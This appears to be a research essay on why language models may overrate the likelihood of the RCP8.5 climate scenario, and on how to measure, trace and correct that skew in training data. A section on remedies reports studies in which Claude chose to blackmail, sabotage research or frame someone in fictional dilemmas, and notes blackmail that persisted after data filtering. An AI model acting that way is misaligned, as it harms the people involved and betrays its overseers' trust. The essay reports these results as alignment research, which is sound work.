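Skewed training text is one of at least four possible reasons why a model might rate climate impacts too confidently. The simplest is the mix of confidence levels in IPCC text. If "high" is the most common label, an unsure model will be right most often by answering "high". On Lu's 612 conclusions, a model that always answered "high" would overrate about 45% and underrate none, even if it had learned nothing about the climate. ClimateX's 300 test sentences, by contrast, include a larger share of low and very high labels than the reports do, so a model that had learned the reports' mix would place too many of them in the middle, as GPT-4 did.

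Researchers could remove this effect by showing a model two statements and asking which one the IPCC is more confident about. Knowing the overall mix of labels would not help the model choose. If models then overrated the severe statement as often as the mild one, the label mix would be a good explanation for the earlier errors.

Another possibility is that post-training rewards confident answers on every subject. There is more evidence for this than for a problem specific to climate. Lacombe and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,053 substances and exposures that a World Health Organization agency had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. It was overconfident there too, by 16% without reasoning and by up to 36% with it. Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions in models' summaries of medical research, and newer models tended to produce more of them.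 Web text is unlikely to have become so much less careful in a year or two, so changes in how developers train assistants are a more likely cause.

The two Llama 3 models complicate this account, since the same company developed both and only the larger one had a strong upward bias. The most informative test would compare a base model with the assistant made from it, using the same statements. If the base model's ratings matched the IPCC's and the assistant's were too high, post-training would be responsible. If both were equally overconfident, the cause would have to come before post-training.

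Role-play cannot be the main cause of Tamang's result, because the models overestimated without a role as well. It may still add to the error, perhaps because the model imitates a popular image of climate scientists as people who issue warnings. In the ice-sheet study, however, models playing specialists gave lower figures than real ones. Lorenz and Fritz also found, in a test on ransomware, that changing the model altered the first estimates twice as much as changing the role, by 4.8 percentage points compared with 2.4. (Differences between models also matter to researchers who use them to score the severity of text, as Galiani and colleagues did.)

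One could test the effect of the scientist role by having a model rate climate and cancer statements as a climate scientist, a statistician and a cancer researcher. If every expert role raised every rating, the model would be imitating authority in general. If only the climate scientist's ratings of climate impacts rose, the model would have learned something about how climate scientists are supposed to talk.

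The remaining possible explanation is that the training text overrepresents extreme scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, cites research in which language models' probabilities were biased towards contexts that are well represented in text and varied between models. Scenario skew would produce this kind of error, but the research did not concern climate. Guesswork and general overconfidence can account for most of the ClimateX results without scenario skew. Tamang's result is equally compatible with scenario skew and the other three explanations.

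Two low-confidence findings from the IPCC's 2021 report could help test whether slanted text causes models' overconfidence. The IPCC has low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones, a category that includes hurricanes, and in historical changes in airborne particles outside the regions affected by northern emissions. Newspapers write constantly about hurricanes and almost never about particles in ice cores. If slanted text is the cause, a model should overrate confidence in the cyclone claim much more than in the particle claim. If it overrates both equally, the balance of the news is probably not the cause. One pair of statements would prove little, but ClimateX contains enough low-confidence sentences to build hundreds of pairs.

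## How can skew be found in a corpus and traced to a model's answers?

Researchers can measure scenario skew in any published corpus with existing search tools. Linking the skew to a model's answers is harder. Tracing tools can find training text that resembles an answer, or estimate which documents made it more likely. But to show that the balance of scenarios affects the answers, researchers would have to change that balance and retrain the model, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

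### Why a random sample is too small

Ceron and colleagues measured political slant by sampling 473,837 documents from the pretraining corpus of OLMo 3. The sample was large enough because about 6% of the documents leaned left or right, which gave them more than 28,000 to study. Emissions scenarios are a much rarer subject. Suppose that one document in 50,000 discusses them (a rate invented for illustration). The same sample would then contain only

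473,837 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 9 documents

If RCP8.5 featured in 40% of all scenario documents, a sample of nine scenario documents would have a margin of error of about 32 percentage points, so the measured share could easily be anything from 8% to 72%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 scenario documents, which would require a random sample of about 50 million documents. At that rate, the whole corpus of 3.87 billion documents would contain about 77,000 scenario documents, so it is easier to search for all of them.

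### Searching the whole corpus

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for corpora of this size. The engine stores every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts all occurrences of "RCP8.5" next to each other, so the engine can count them by finding only the first and last. In RedPajama, a corpus of about 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the public version also covers the Pile, C4 and the full training data of OLMo 2 (4.6 trillion tokens).

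Such an index is several times larger than the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44% of the text's size and indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine, though a search can take several seconds or more. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) offers a similar search and also counts web domains and dates. Those counts could show whether scenario text comes mostly from journals, newspapers or campaign sites.

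A search for "RCP8.5" can miss "RCP 8.5" and "RCP-8.5". The basic count is of occurrences rather than documents, so a paper that names RCP8.5 a hundred times adds a hundred to the count. When a search combines several terms and one has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the count from a random subset and can wrongly return zero. Researchers should therefore retrieve documents by scenario name first and apply other conditions afterwards.

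A search for scenario names would still miss most news coverage, which rarely includes them. A second search should look for temperatures mentioned near "2100" or "end of the century". *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) could help catch rewordings, since it finds passages with changed, added or missing words in under 0.3 seconds in corpora of trillions of words. It has found copies of test questions in training data that earlier methods missed.

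### Sorting the uses

Someone then has to record how each passage uses the scenario. The examples in the table are invented.

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Under business as usual (RCP8.5), the fishery collapses by 2080 |
| Worst case | The dam would hold even under RCP8.5, an extreme case |
| One of several | Yields fall by 3% under RCP2.6, 6% under RCP4.5 and 12% under RCP8.5 |
| Criticism | RCP8.5 assumes far more coal than anyone is likely to burn |
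| No reason given | We ran the model under RCP8.5 |

The "no reason given" label keeps researchers from forcing ambiguous passages into the other groups. The survey of fisheries papers suggests that this label may apply to many passages.

With 77,000 documents, a language model would have to do most of the labelling. Even a fairly accurate one can give the wrong totals. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages criticise RCP8.5, and that the model detects 80% of them but also mislabels 5% of the other 900. It would label 80 + 45 = 125 passages as criticism, a quarter too many. People can estimate both error rates by labelling a sample themselves, and then correct the total:

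true share = (12.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 10%

The sample needs enough examples of each label. If people labelled 200 random passages, only about 20 would be criticism, and an estimated detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so they should label extra passages from the rare groups. At least two people should label each passage independently, because a model's accuracy means little where people disagree about the right answer. The two annotators in the study by Ceron and colleagues agreed closely about environmental protection but only moderately about financial policy.

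A labelling model may also apply its own definitions, as Alloula and colleagues found with judgements of safety. They expected models to follow a new definition more easily if the labels were arbitrary numbers instead of "safe" and "unsafe", which already have strong meanings from training. A researcher could likewise replace the label "baseline" with a number and define that number in the instructions.

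The most worrying error would come from a labelling model that already associates RCP8.5 with business as usual and so labels neutral passages as describing it that way. To test for this, a researcher could swap the names RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 in passages that give no other clue to the scenario, then check that the labels stay the same.

### Counting what the model actually read

Developers repeat some documents in training and drop others, so a count of the available text can misrepresent what a model was trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the amount of text from each source before and after this selection. The last column is the amount after selection divided by the amount before.

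| Source | Available (billion tokens) | Used in pretraining (billion tokens) | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Papers from the preprint site arXiv | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 |

A passage in a scientific PDF therefore had about 1.5 times the weight of a passage on a web page, on average. Differences among web pages can be much larger. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the developers discard the lowest-quality 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. Suppose 100 pages discuss scenarios, and five of them are polished explainers that call RCP8.5 business as usual. If those five appeared seven times each and 55 other pages appeared once, the explainers would make up 35 of the 90 copies in training, or 39%, up from 5% of the original pages.

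The quality filter could well favour such explainers, since its examples of good text included chatbot conversations and simple explanations from Reddit. The weights also have to come from the training run being studied, because developers can mix the same sources very differently. In *Olmix* (2026), which compares two ways of choosing the mix, arXiv papers made up 0.33% of the available text, but 2.3% of one mix and 3.7% of the other.

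Midtraining data needs a separate count because Tice and colleagues found that text seen late in training can have more influence. OLMo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens, 5% of them from scientific PDFs. It also contains Reddit discussions that a language model rewrote as quiz questions, and a similar rewrite of a climate discussion could easily leave out the scenario's name.

The dates of the text matter too. The web pages and scientific PDFs in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus end in December 2024, so OLMo 3 could not have learned from them that scientists retired SSP5-8.5 in 2026.

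### Comparing the shares with likelihoods

The researcher can now divide each scenario's weighted share by its likelihood in a reference distribution that they chose before seeing the counts. They can calculate this ratio once for all uses and once for only those that present a scenario as the expected future. Suppose RCP8.5 has a likelihood of 5% and accounts for 40% of all uses, but only 15% of those that present a scenario as the expected future. The ratios are then 8 and 3. A model that learned only from frequency would be exposed to the skew of 8, while one that took account of how writers describe each scenario would be exposed to the skew of 3.

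### Tracing an answer to matching text

The simplest way to trace an answer is to look for its wording in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo models. It finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely they match the subject of the question and answer. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens took about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

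If a chatbot called RCP8.5 "business as usual", the tool might find an explainer that uses the same sentence. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model might have given the same answer without that document, after training on thousands of similar sentences.

Exact matching is especially weak for numbers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching text in the reasoning before the decision and about 1% in the decision itself. If a model gave RCP8.5 a probability of 30%, the tool might trace phrases in the model's explanation but find nothing useful about the "30%".

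Rewording also breaks up the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first much less often than another method did. If a model had absorbed RCP8.5's assumptions and expressed them in its own words, they would be just as hard to trace.

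Readers of OLMoTrace results may also infer a source that does not exist. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the tool merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the corpus. For example, one document might contain "the business-as-usual scenario, RCP8.5" and another "RCP8.5, leads to 4.4 °C", while no document contains the full sentence.

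### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address the causal question directly: how would the answer change if a particular document had been missing from training? Retraining the model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its prediction of a text. If the gradients for the document and the answer point in similar directions, training on the document should have made the answer more likely. H describes how the model's error across all its training data curves as the parameters change, which determines how far one document can move them.

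For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) approximated H and compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, which let them score all 365 million texts in the corpus of a model that size.

The most influential texts often did not state the fact in question. Many only reinforced general expectations, such as which names or places are common, and a keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact. For a climate answer, the method might therefore pick out general writing about catastrophe rather than a paper on RCP8.5. That result could accurately reflect how the model learned, but it would be hard to distinguish from an error in the estimate.

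Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested such estimates by training small models in pairs, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that supported certain facts. For facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence functions ranked the relevant sentences highly. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences from Wikipedia and 35% of those from another corpus mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France.

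The experiment also showed that it is hard to remove a belief by removing text. The full Wikipedia model learned roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus supported well, and its partner still learned all but 261 of them. Similarly, a model might still treat RCP8.5 as normal after a developer removes every document that names it.

Scenario skew is also hard to trace because it comes from thousands of documents together. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mix are different interventions, and that adding up documents' individual influence scores does not give their effect as a group. They cite an experiment on toxic language in which removing the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%,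 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reviews studies in which estimated influence sometimes corresponded only weakly to the effect of filtering or reweighting the data. Influence scores are still useful for deciding what to test. A researcher could score each document for its influence on the answer "4.4 °C" and on the answer "2.8 °C", then subtract the second score from the first to find text that favours the hotter answer. Testing whether that text matters still requires retraining the model.

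### Asking the model for its belief

A direct question has to define the event, for example by asking for the probability that heating in 2100 will exceed 7.25 watts per square metre, the boundary between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5 used earlier. The researcher should word the question in many ways, turn off web search, and start a new conversation each time so that one question does not influence the next.

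Related questions, such as how much coal the world will use in 2100, show whether the model uses its stated probability. The most useful comparison is between questions that name a scenario and questions that do not. Suppose a model answers 2.7 °C for SSP2-4.5, 4.4 °C for SSP5-8.5, and 3.4 °C when the question names no scenario. If its open answer is a mixture of the other two, the weight on SSP5-8.5 is

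(3.4 − 2.7) ÷ (4.4 − 2.7) ≈ 41%

The model may also give such a future a 5% chance when asked directly. That probability would be roughly right, but the model's other answers would not reflect it. The calculation is crude, because other scenarios could also be influencing those answers, but comparing the same figure across models would still reveal a difference between them.

The format of the answer can change the result. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for several estimates of a probability, with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Weighting the average of the same answers made almost no difference, so the request itself must have changed the estimates. For an event with a 3% chance, an error of that size could double the answer. Researchers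 should therefore use the same format for every model and rely mainly on differences between models.

A model can also give the same answer every time a question is repeated and still change it when given misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, chose 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. The model was more likely to keep a correct answer when it also answered related questions correctly, which is a good reason to ask about coal and emissions as well as temperature.

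Two models can even give the same estimate and respond differently to new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told models about 64 coin tosses, gave them more tosses, and measured how far their estimates moved. An ideal observer would give the original evidence the weight of 64 tosses, however it was presented. The nine models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed every result, and 9 to 151 when the prompt gave only the totals. Under one wording of the question, no evidence changed the models' estimate of a stated probability, while under another that estimate had the weight of 54 tosses.

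A climate test should therefore include a second stage that gives every model the same new evidence, such as the 2026 judgement on SSP5-8.5, and repeats the questions. If one model's answers change much less than another's, their first answers were not equally firm, even if the numbers were identical.

### The missing experiment

The hypothesis is that a larger share of RCP8.5 text makes a model treat that future as more likely. One could test this directly by training matched models on corpora that differ only in how much of the text covers each scenario. For a sense of scale, each training run by Tice and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens and cost roughly $35,000. At OLMo 3's average of about 1,500 tokens per document, a corpus of that size would have around 360 million documents. At the rate assumed above, about 7,000 of them would be on scenarios.

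The researchers would start by removing all scenario documents and all unlabelled projections for 2100. They would then add back 7,000 documents in two versions, one with RCP8.5 in 10% of the documents and the other with it in 70%. The remaining documents would use RCP4.5. In both versions, the documents should cover the same subjects, come from the same kinds of source and appear at the same points in training. Papers that report results for both pathways would be ideal, because an editor could cut each one down to either pathway and leave the rest unchanged.

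Both versions should contain the same explicit statements about how likely the scenarios are. Otherwise, the experiment would not separate the effect of how often a scenario appears from the effect of statements that RCP8.5 is business as usual.

Results can vary between training runs by chance, so each version needs several models. Five models per version would cost about $350,000. All ten would answer the same questions before and after identical post-training. If the models weighted scenarios only by how often they appear in the training text, the weight on RCP8.5 implied by their open answers would rise from 10% in one version to 70% in the other. Using the temperatures above, their average estimate of warming would rise from about 2.9 to 3.9 °C.

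| Result when the RCP8.5 share rises from 10% to 70% | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Stated probabilities, open answers and related estimates all shift towards RCP8.5, while answers about named scenarios stay correct | Confirms the hypothesis |
| None of them shifts by a meaningful amount, and answers about named scenarios are correct | Refutes the hypothesis for models and corpora of this kind |
| Open answers shift but stated probabilities do not | Frequency affects what a model assumes, not the probability it gives when asked |
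| Base models shift but the assistants made from them do not | Post-training removes the effect |
| Answers about named scenarios are wrong | The models have not learned enough about scenarios to test the hypothesis |

The size of a "meaningful" increase needs to be defined in advance. If the implied weight typically varied by 5 points between runs, finding no difference between the two sets of five models would rule out an increase of more than about 7 points. Simple frequency matching predicts an increase of 60 points, so this result would clearly refute it.

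Researchers could train a second set of ten models on the same documents with the scenario names removed. If only these models' answers shifted, the main problem would be text that omits the scenario, rather than the number of studies that use RCP8.5.

The result could also help explain existing models' answers. Suppose the implied weight rose by 18 points, or 0.3 points for each point of RCP8.5's share. If RCP8.5 made up 40% of OLMo 3's scenario text but had a 5% likelihood, the excess of 35 points would add about 10 points to the weight. Researchers could compare that prediction with OLMo 3's answers. If OLMo 3 overestimated RCP8.5 by 30 points, most of the error would probably have another cause, such as post-training or the way its sources describe the scenario.

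## Which changes to training data could correct the skew?

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to correct scenario skew in a language model, so the evidence for each remedy comes from experiments on other topics. Those experiments give some support to adding text that states how likely the scenarios are, and to giving the model a current assessment when it answers. They give the least support to deleting RCP8.5 studies, which would deprive the model of sound knowledge about a very hot world and might barely change its predictions.

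### Removing documents

The most thorough test of removal is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons. They searched every training document for a list of technical terms. The simplest filter deleted every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining corpus. Another filter used a small classifier to recheck the flagged midtraining documents and kept nearly half of them.

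They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. When the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology. Their scores on other subjects did not fall. The models also resisted learning the material during further training on 300 million tokens of it. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training, although the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

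A developer could copy the method with "RCP8.5" and "SSP5-8.5" as search terms, but this would delete the wrong texts. It would remove papers that name the scenario their results depend on and keep a news article that reports "up to 4.4 °C by 2100" without naming one. In the invented set of 100 texts used earlier, 20 of the 40 hot texts name their scenario. Deleting those 20 lowers the hot scenario's share of all the texts from 40% to 25%, but its share of the unlabelled texts, which most resemble a user's question, stays at two-thirds. The filter would also delete the 2026 paper that called such emissions implausible, along with most other criticism of RCP8.5.

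A classifier that recognised how each text uses the scenario could avoid those mistakes, but filtering might still remove findings that a developer wants to keep and leave in place the expectation that the future will be very hot. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, which need no precise knowledge. The expectation of a very hot future is probably closer to a tendency, because a model can pick it up from thousands of texts that never state it, while the yield of maize at 4 °C of warming is a precise fact.

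Those findings are worth keeping because a study of harvests under RCP8.5 is also a study of harvests at roughly 4 °C of warming. That much warming is still possible, and, as Dessler noted, few other studies cover it. A model trained without the RCP8.5 literature would be little help to a city trying to learn how 4 °C would affect its water supply. The resistance to relearning, an advantage when the subject is weapons, would make this gap hard to fill later.

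*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removal often fails in post-training too, where a model can keep an unwanted behaviour after the bad examples are deleted. They traced two such behaviours, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the "teacher" model that had written the example replies. Having a different teacher answer a small set of prompts removed the behaviours, but dropping those prompts did not. This suggests that replacing text can work where deleting it fails. But if a language model writes the corrected climate documents and treats RCP8.5 as normal, it might pass that view on.

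### Changing how much each document counts

Instead of deleting documents, a developer can use some of them less often and repeat others. To match the text to a reference distribution, each scenario's documents would get the weight

weight = likelihood ÷ share of the text

In the earlier invented example, the hot, middle and cool scenarios made up 40%, 30% and 30% of the text and had likelihoods of 3%, 70% and 27%. Their weights would be 0.075, about 2.3 and 0.9. Training would then use only three of every 40 hot documents, which loses nearly as much knowledge as deleting them all.

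A narrower version would reweight only the texts that name no scenario. In the set of 100, these are 20 texts for the hot scenario and five each for the middle and cool ones. Weights of 0.045, 4.2 and 1.6 respectively would bring their shares into line with the scenarios' likelihoods, and the 70 labelled texts would stay as they are. Using a few texts about four times each is not unusual, since OLMo 3's developers repeat their best web pages seven times. The main work would be finding and labelling the texts, most of which contain no convenient search term.

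Giving journals more weight and newspapers less would be simpler and should reduce the severity shift, but it could worsen the scenario skew, since RCP8.5 is most prominent in journals.

Any benefit from reweighting is still hypothetical. The upsampling results of Tice and colleagues suggest that a model's answers would not change in proportion to the weights, so a developer would have to try several settings and measure the answers each time. Doing this in midtraining would take much less compute than repeating pretraining.

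### Adding documents that state the likelihoods

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published detailed results on adding text, though its aim was to change Claude's behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on fictional dilemmas in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different sets of conversations, with these results:

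| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude declines the bad option in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, but Claude also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

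Including reasons in the replies made much more difference than giving the correct choice alone. The model trained on the advice conversations did best in a broader check for misaligned behaviour, even though those conversations were the least like the test. When the team skipped the last step in preparing these conversations, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

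Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, these documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, the documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from conversations with the same information. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar facts may teach the assistant to make things up.

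For climate, the equivalent would be a varied set of encyclopedia entries, explainers and lecture notes that give current estimates of each scenario's likelihood. If reasons matter as much here, the documents should explain why a five-fold increase in coal use no longer looks plausible. A model that learned the reasons might also change its estimates of coal demand and its choice of scenario for a port's flood plan, while one that learned only the sentence "RCP8.5 is implausible" might just repeat it. The documents should also say outright that RCP8.5 is not business as usual, because the models that Davidson and colleagues trained kept confirming an old answer when no text contradicted it.

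The amount of text need not be large. Thirty million tokens would be 0.03% of OLMo 3's midtraining mix, so most of the work would be having specialists check the documents. But nobody has tested whether such documents would correct a model's probabilities, and there are reasons to doubt it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. A language model with the same weakness could state that scientists consider RCP8.5 implausible and still use it for its own calculations.

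Adding documents can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology into midtraining, hoping to override the real knowledge, but further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on the test, and that documents rewritten one at a time did not form a coherent set of beliefs. Accurate climate documents would be consistent with one another, but they would also mention RCP8.5 thousands more times, which could strengthen the association between climate change and its most extreme scenario.

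### Why a probability is harder to correct than conduct

A document saying that Claude should never blackmail anyone describes a policy that Anthropic can set itself, but no company can set the chance of 4 °C of warming. The right figure depends on evidence about energy, policy and the climate, and it will change. Documents that give the 2026 figure could make a model as hard to update in 2036 as the old RCP8.5 literature may make current models.

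Correcting a probability estimate also has a different goal from reducing a behaviour such as blackmail. A lower rate of blackmail is always better, so a developer can keep adding text until the behaviour disappears, but an estimate can be too low as well as too high. If an outcome has a 5% chance, training that moves the model's estimate from 40% to 5% corrects it, and more of the same training would make it too low.

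Probability estimates are also harder to grade than a choice such as blackmail, which a reader can identify from a single reply. If Claude gives 4 °C of warming a 5% chance, no one will be able to say clearly, even in 2100, whether that estimate was right, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Developers can only compare the estimate with published ones, or check the model's calibration on other forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

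### Keeping the condition in the same sentence

Authors and editors could correct some of the skew by changing how they word findings, before developers collect any text. The table shows three versions of an invented result about maize.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| News report | Maize yields will fall by 24% by 2100 |
| Journal abstract | Under RCP8.5, maize yields fall by 24% by 2100 |
| Rewritten | If emissions were as high as in RCP8.5, which scenario designers called implausible in 2026, maize yields would fall by 24% by 2100, at about 4.3 °C of warming |

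The rewritten sentence applies "implausible" to the emissions, not to the temperature or the harvest. It includes the date of that judgement, so a reader in 2035 will know to check for a newer one. It also gives the temperature, which keeps the result useful to someone who expects lower emissions but wants to plan for a climate that responds strongly to them. All of this belongs in one sentence because quotations, summaries and search results often include only one.

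The benefit for language models is a hypothesis. Wu and colleagues' study of beliefs about the self indirectly supports it, because presenting statements as worksheet examples roughly halved their effect on the model's own answers. Since the effect did not disappear, the extra clause may give only partial protection. Peters and Chin-Yee's results also call for caution, because many chatbots dropped the limits of a finding when they summarised it. If every paper used the same clause, a model might also learn it as a stock phrase that follows the name RCP8.5 and still assume a very hot future when nobody names a scenario.

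Developers who apply this to old papers should add the judgement as a dated note and leave the original sentence unchanged. Rewriting the sentence could make a 2015 paper appear to cite a 2026 decision, and a corpus full of such anachronisms would mislead a model about what scientists knew and when. The matched-corpus experiment described earlier could test the idea by training five more models on the same documents with rewritten sentences, which would cost about $175,000.

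### Marking each document with its source and date

A developer can also leave the text unchanged and train the model with a label at the start of each document that gives its origin, a method called *metadata conditioning*. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the label is a web address such as Wikipedia's. The model trains on labelled documents for the first 90% of training and plain ones for the last 10%, so that it also works when a user supplies no label.

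Adding dates to training texts could help because the share of the literature about extreme scenarios changes over time. In an invented example, a corpus has 900 old texts, 40% of them about the hottest scenario, and 100 recent texts, 10% of them about that scenario. Without dates, the model learns an overall share of 37%. With dates, it could learn that the share in recent texts is 10% and use that figure to answer today's questions. Labelling texts by source would help less, because studies that rely on RCP8.5 and papers that criticise it often appear in the same journals.

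Research so far has mostly asked whether labels make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for a document's quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training. This is discouraging for a scheme that would label each text "reliable" or "worst case", though the goal of such a scheme is better-judged probabilities rather than faster learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with made-up aliases is more relevant, since their model learned more from text that carried a reliable source's marker, but the effect was small.

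Labels can also make models worse at some tasks, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in tests on artificial languages with known rules. A model that can rely on the label learns less about how to infer context from the text itself, so it performs worse when a prompt is short. "How much will the world warm by 2100?" is a short prompt with no label, so labels could work worst for the users most exposed to scenario skew.

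The labels are easy to add, but the dates are hard to get right. Cheng and colleagues found that recent web crawls contain many old pages, so a page may have been collected years after it was written. Even a recent publication date does not show that a paper reflects the current view, because studies that use RCP8.5 were still appearing at about 30 a day in May 2026.

### Retrieving a current assessment at answer time

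Retrieval avoids retraining, because the model answers from passages that a search system adds to its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not learned the removed biology, but they answered questions about it well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model could use the 2026 judgement on SSP5-8.5 in the same way, even if its training data did not include it.

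A model that retrieves a paper from 2014 could also be misled. In the study of stale documents, a single outdated document was enough to overturn most of GPT-5.5's correct medical answers, so a climate assistant needs a search system that prioritises current sources. Someone has to keep the collection up to date, and the system has to search it for every relevant question. The system also has to identify which questions are relevant. A request for a port's flood plan may not mention warming, and the assistant might then rely on what it learned in training.

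*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can misinterpret what it retrieves, so it may answer wrongly even when it has the right passage. Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but a model that misreads a passage will then misread it the same way every time.

An assistant restricted to IPCC reports would also go several years without information on the retirement of SSP5-8.5. The current assessment, which dates from 2021 to 2023, treats it as one of five core scenarios, and the next assessment will not be complete until 2029 or 2030. For now, a useful collection would have to include the 2026 scenario paper and some published projections of future emissions.

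### Who decides what balance means?

Each of these remedies needs a target. The IPCC's reports are a good standard for conditional statements, such as how far seas would rise under a given scenario, and for how strong the evidence is. But in its physical science reports, the IPCC does not estimate how likely the scenarios are, so a developer who defers to it on everything still has no reference distribution for them.

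A rival target comes from people who think official bodies overstate climate risk. Nalven (2026), in *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change*, a guest post on the blog of the climatologist Judith Curry, proposes that models adopt what he calls "climate realism". He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT and Gemini four documents that favour this view, two of them his own. All three models then adopted its language, and all three told him that the change would not outlast the conversation. He concludes that the remedy lies with governments, which could require changes as a condition of buying AI services. His main demands are that models

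- separate observations from projections and give a confidence level for each
- train on dissenting scientists in proportion to their presence in peer-reviewed literature
- stop treating the precautionary principle as if it were a scientific finding

The first of these is much like IPCC practice, and a model that followed it carefully would mislead people less about RCP8.5. The second, a rule that text should mirror the literature, would preserve the skew because RCP8.5 already features in a large share of peer-reviewed work.

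Nalven's evidence is also weaker than his conclusion. He first asked models about the main cause of climate change, and he attributes their answer, human activity, to the frequency of "99% consensus" in their training text, but he did not count how often the phrase occurs. A statement can also be common because it is well supported, unlike a scenario that became common because modellers needed a strong signal. He calls his method "vibe prompting" and accepts that the models' conversion "proves nothing about truth". The conversion does show how easily the choice of documents can steer an answer, and a collection of IPCC reports could steer one just as easily.

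The documents he chose were contested. One was the Energy Department's 2025 report, which Curry co-wrote. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, counted more than 2,300 public comments by the day the comment period closed, the same day Dessler and Kopp's group published its critical review.

Claude generated the proposal's appendix, *The Anthropic Framing of a Climate Realism LLM Design* (2025), for Nalven; it is not an Anthropic document. One of its six reforms, "Resist catastrophizing", would have models give IPCC confidence ratings and probabilities whenever they discuss an extreme scenario, which people on either side could accept. But none of the six is about resisting complacency. The appendix also describes an earlier set of instructions, which Google's Bard wrote for Nalven in 2023. These included the claim that people have exaggerated the risks of climate change, and because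 they assume that conclusion from the start, they can't serve as a neutral measure of skew.

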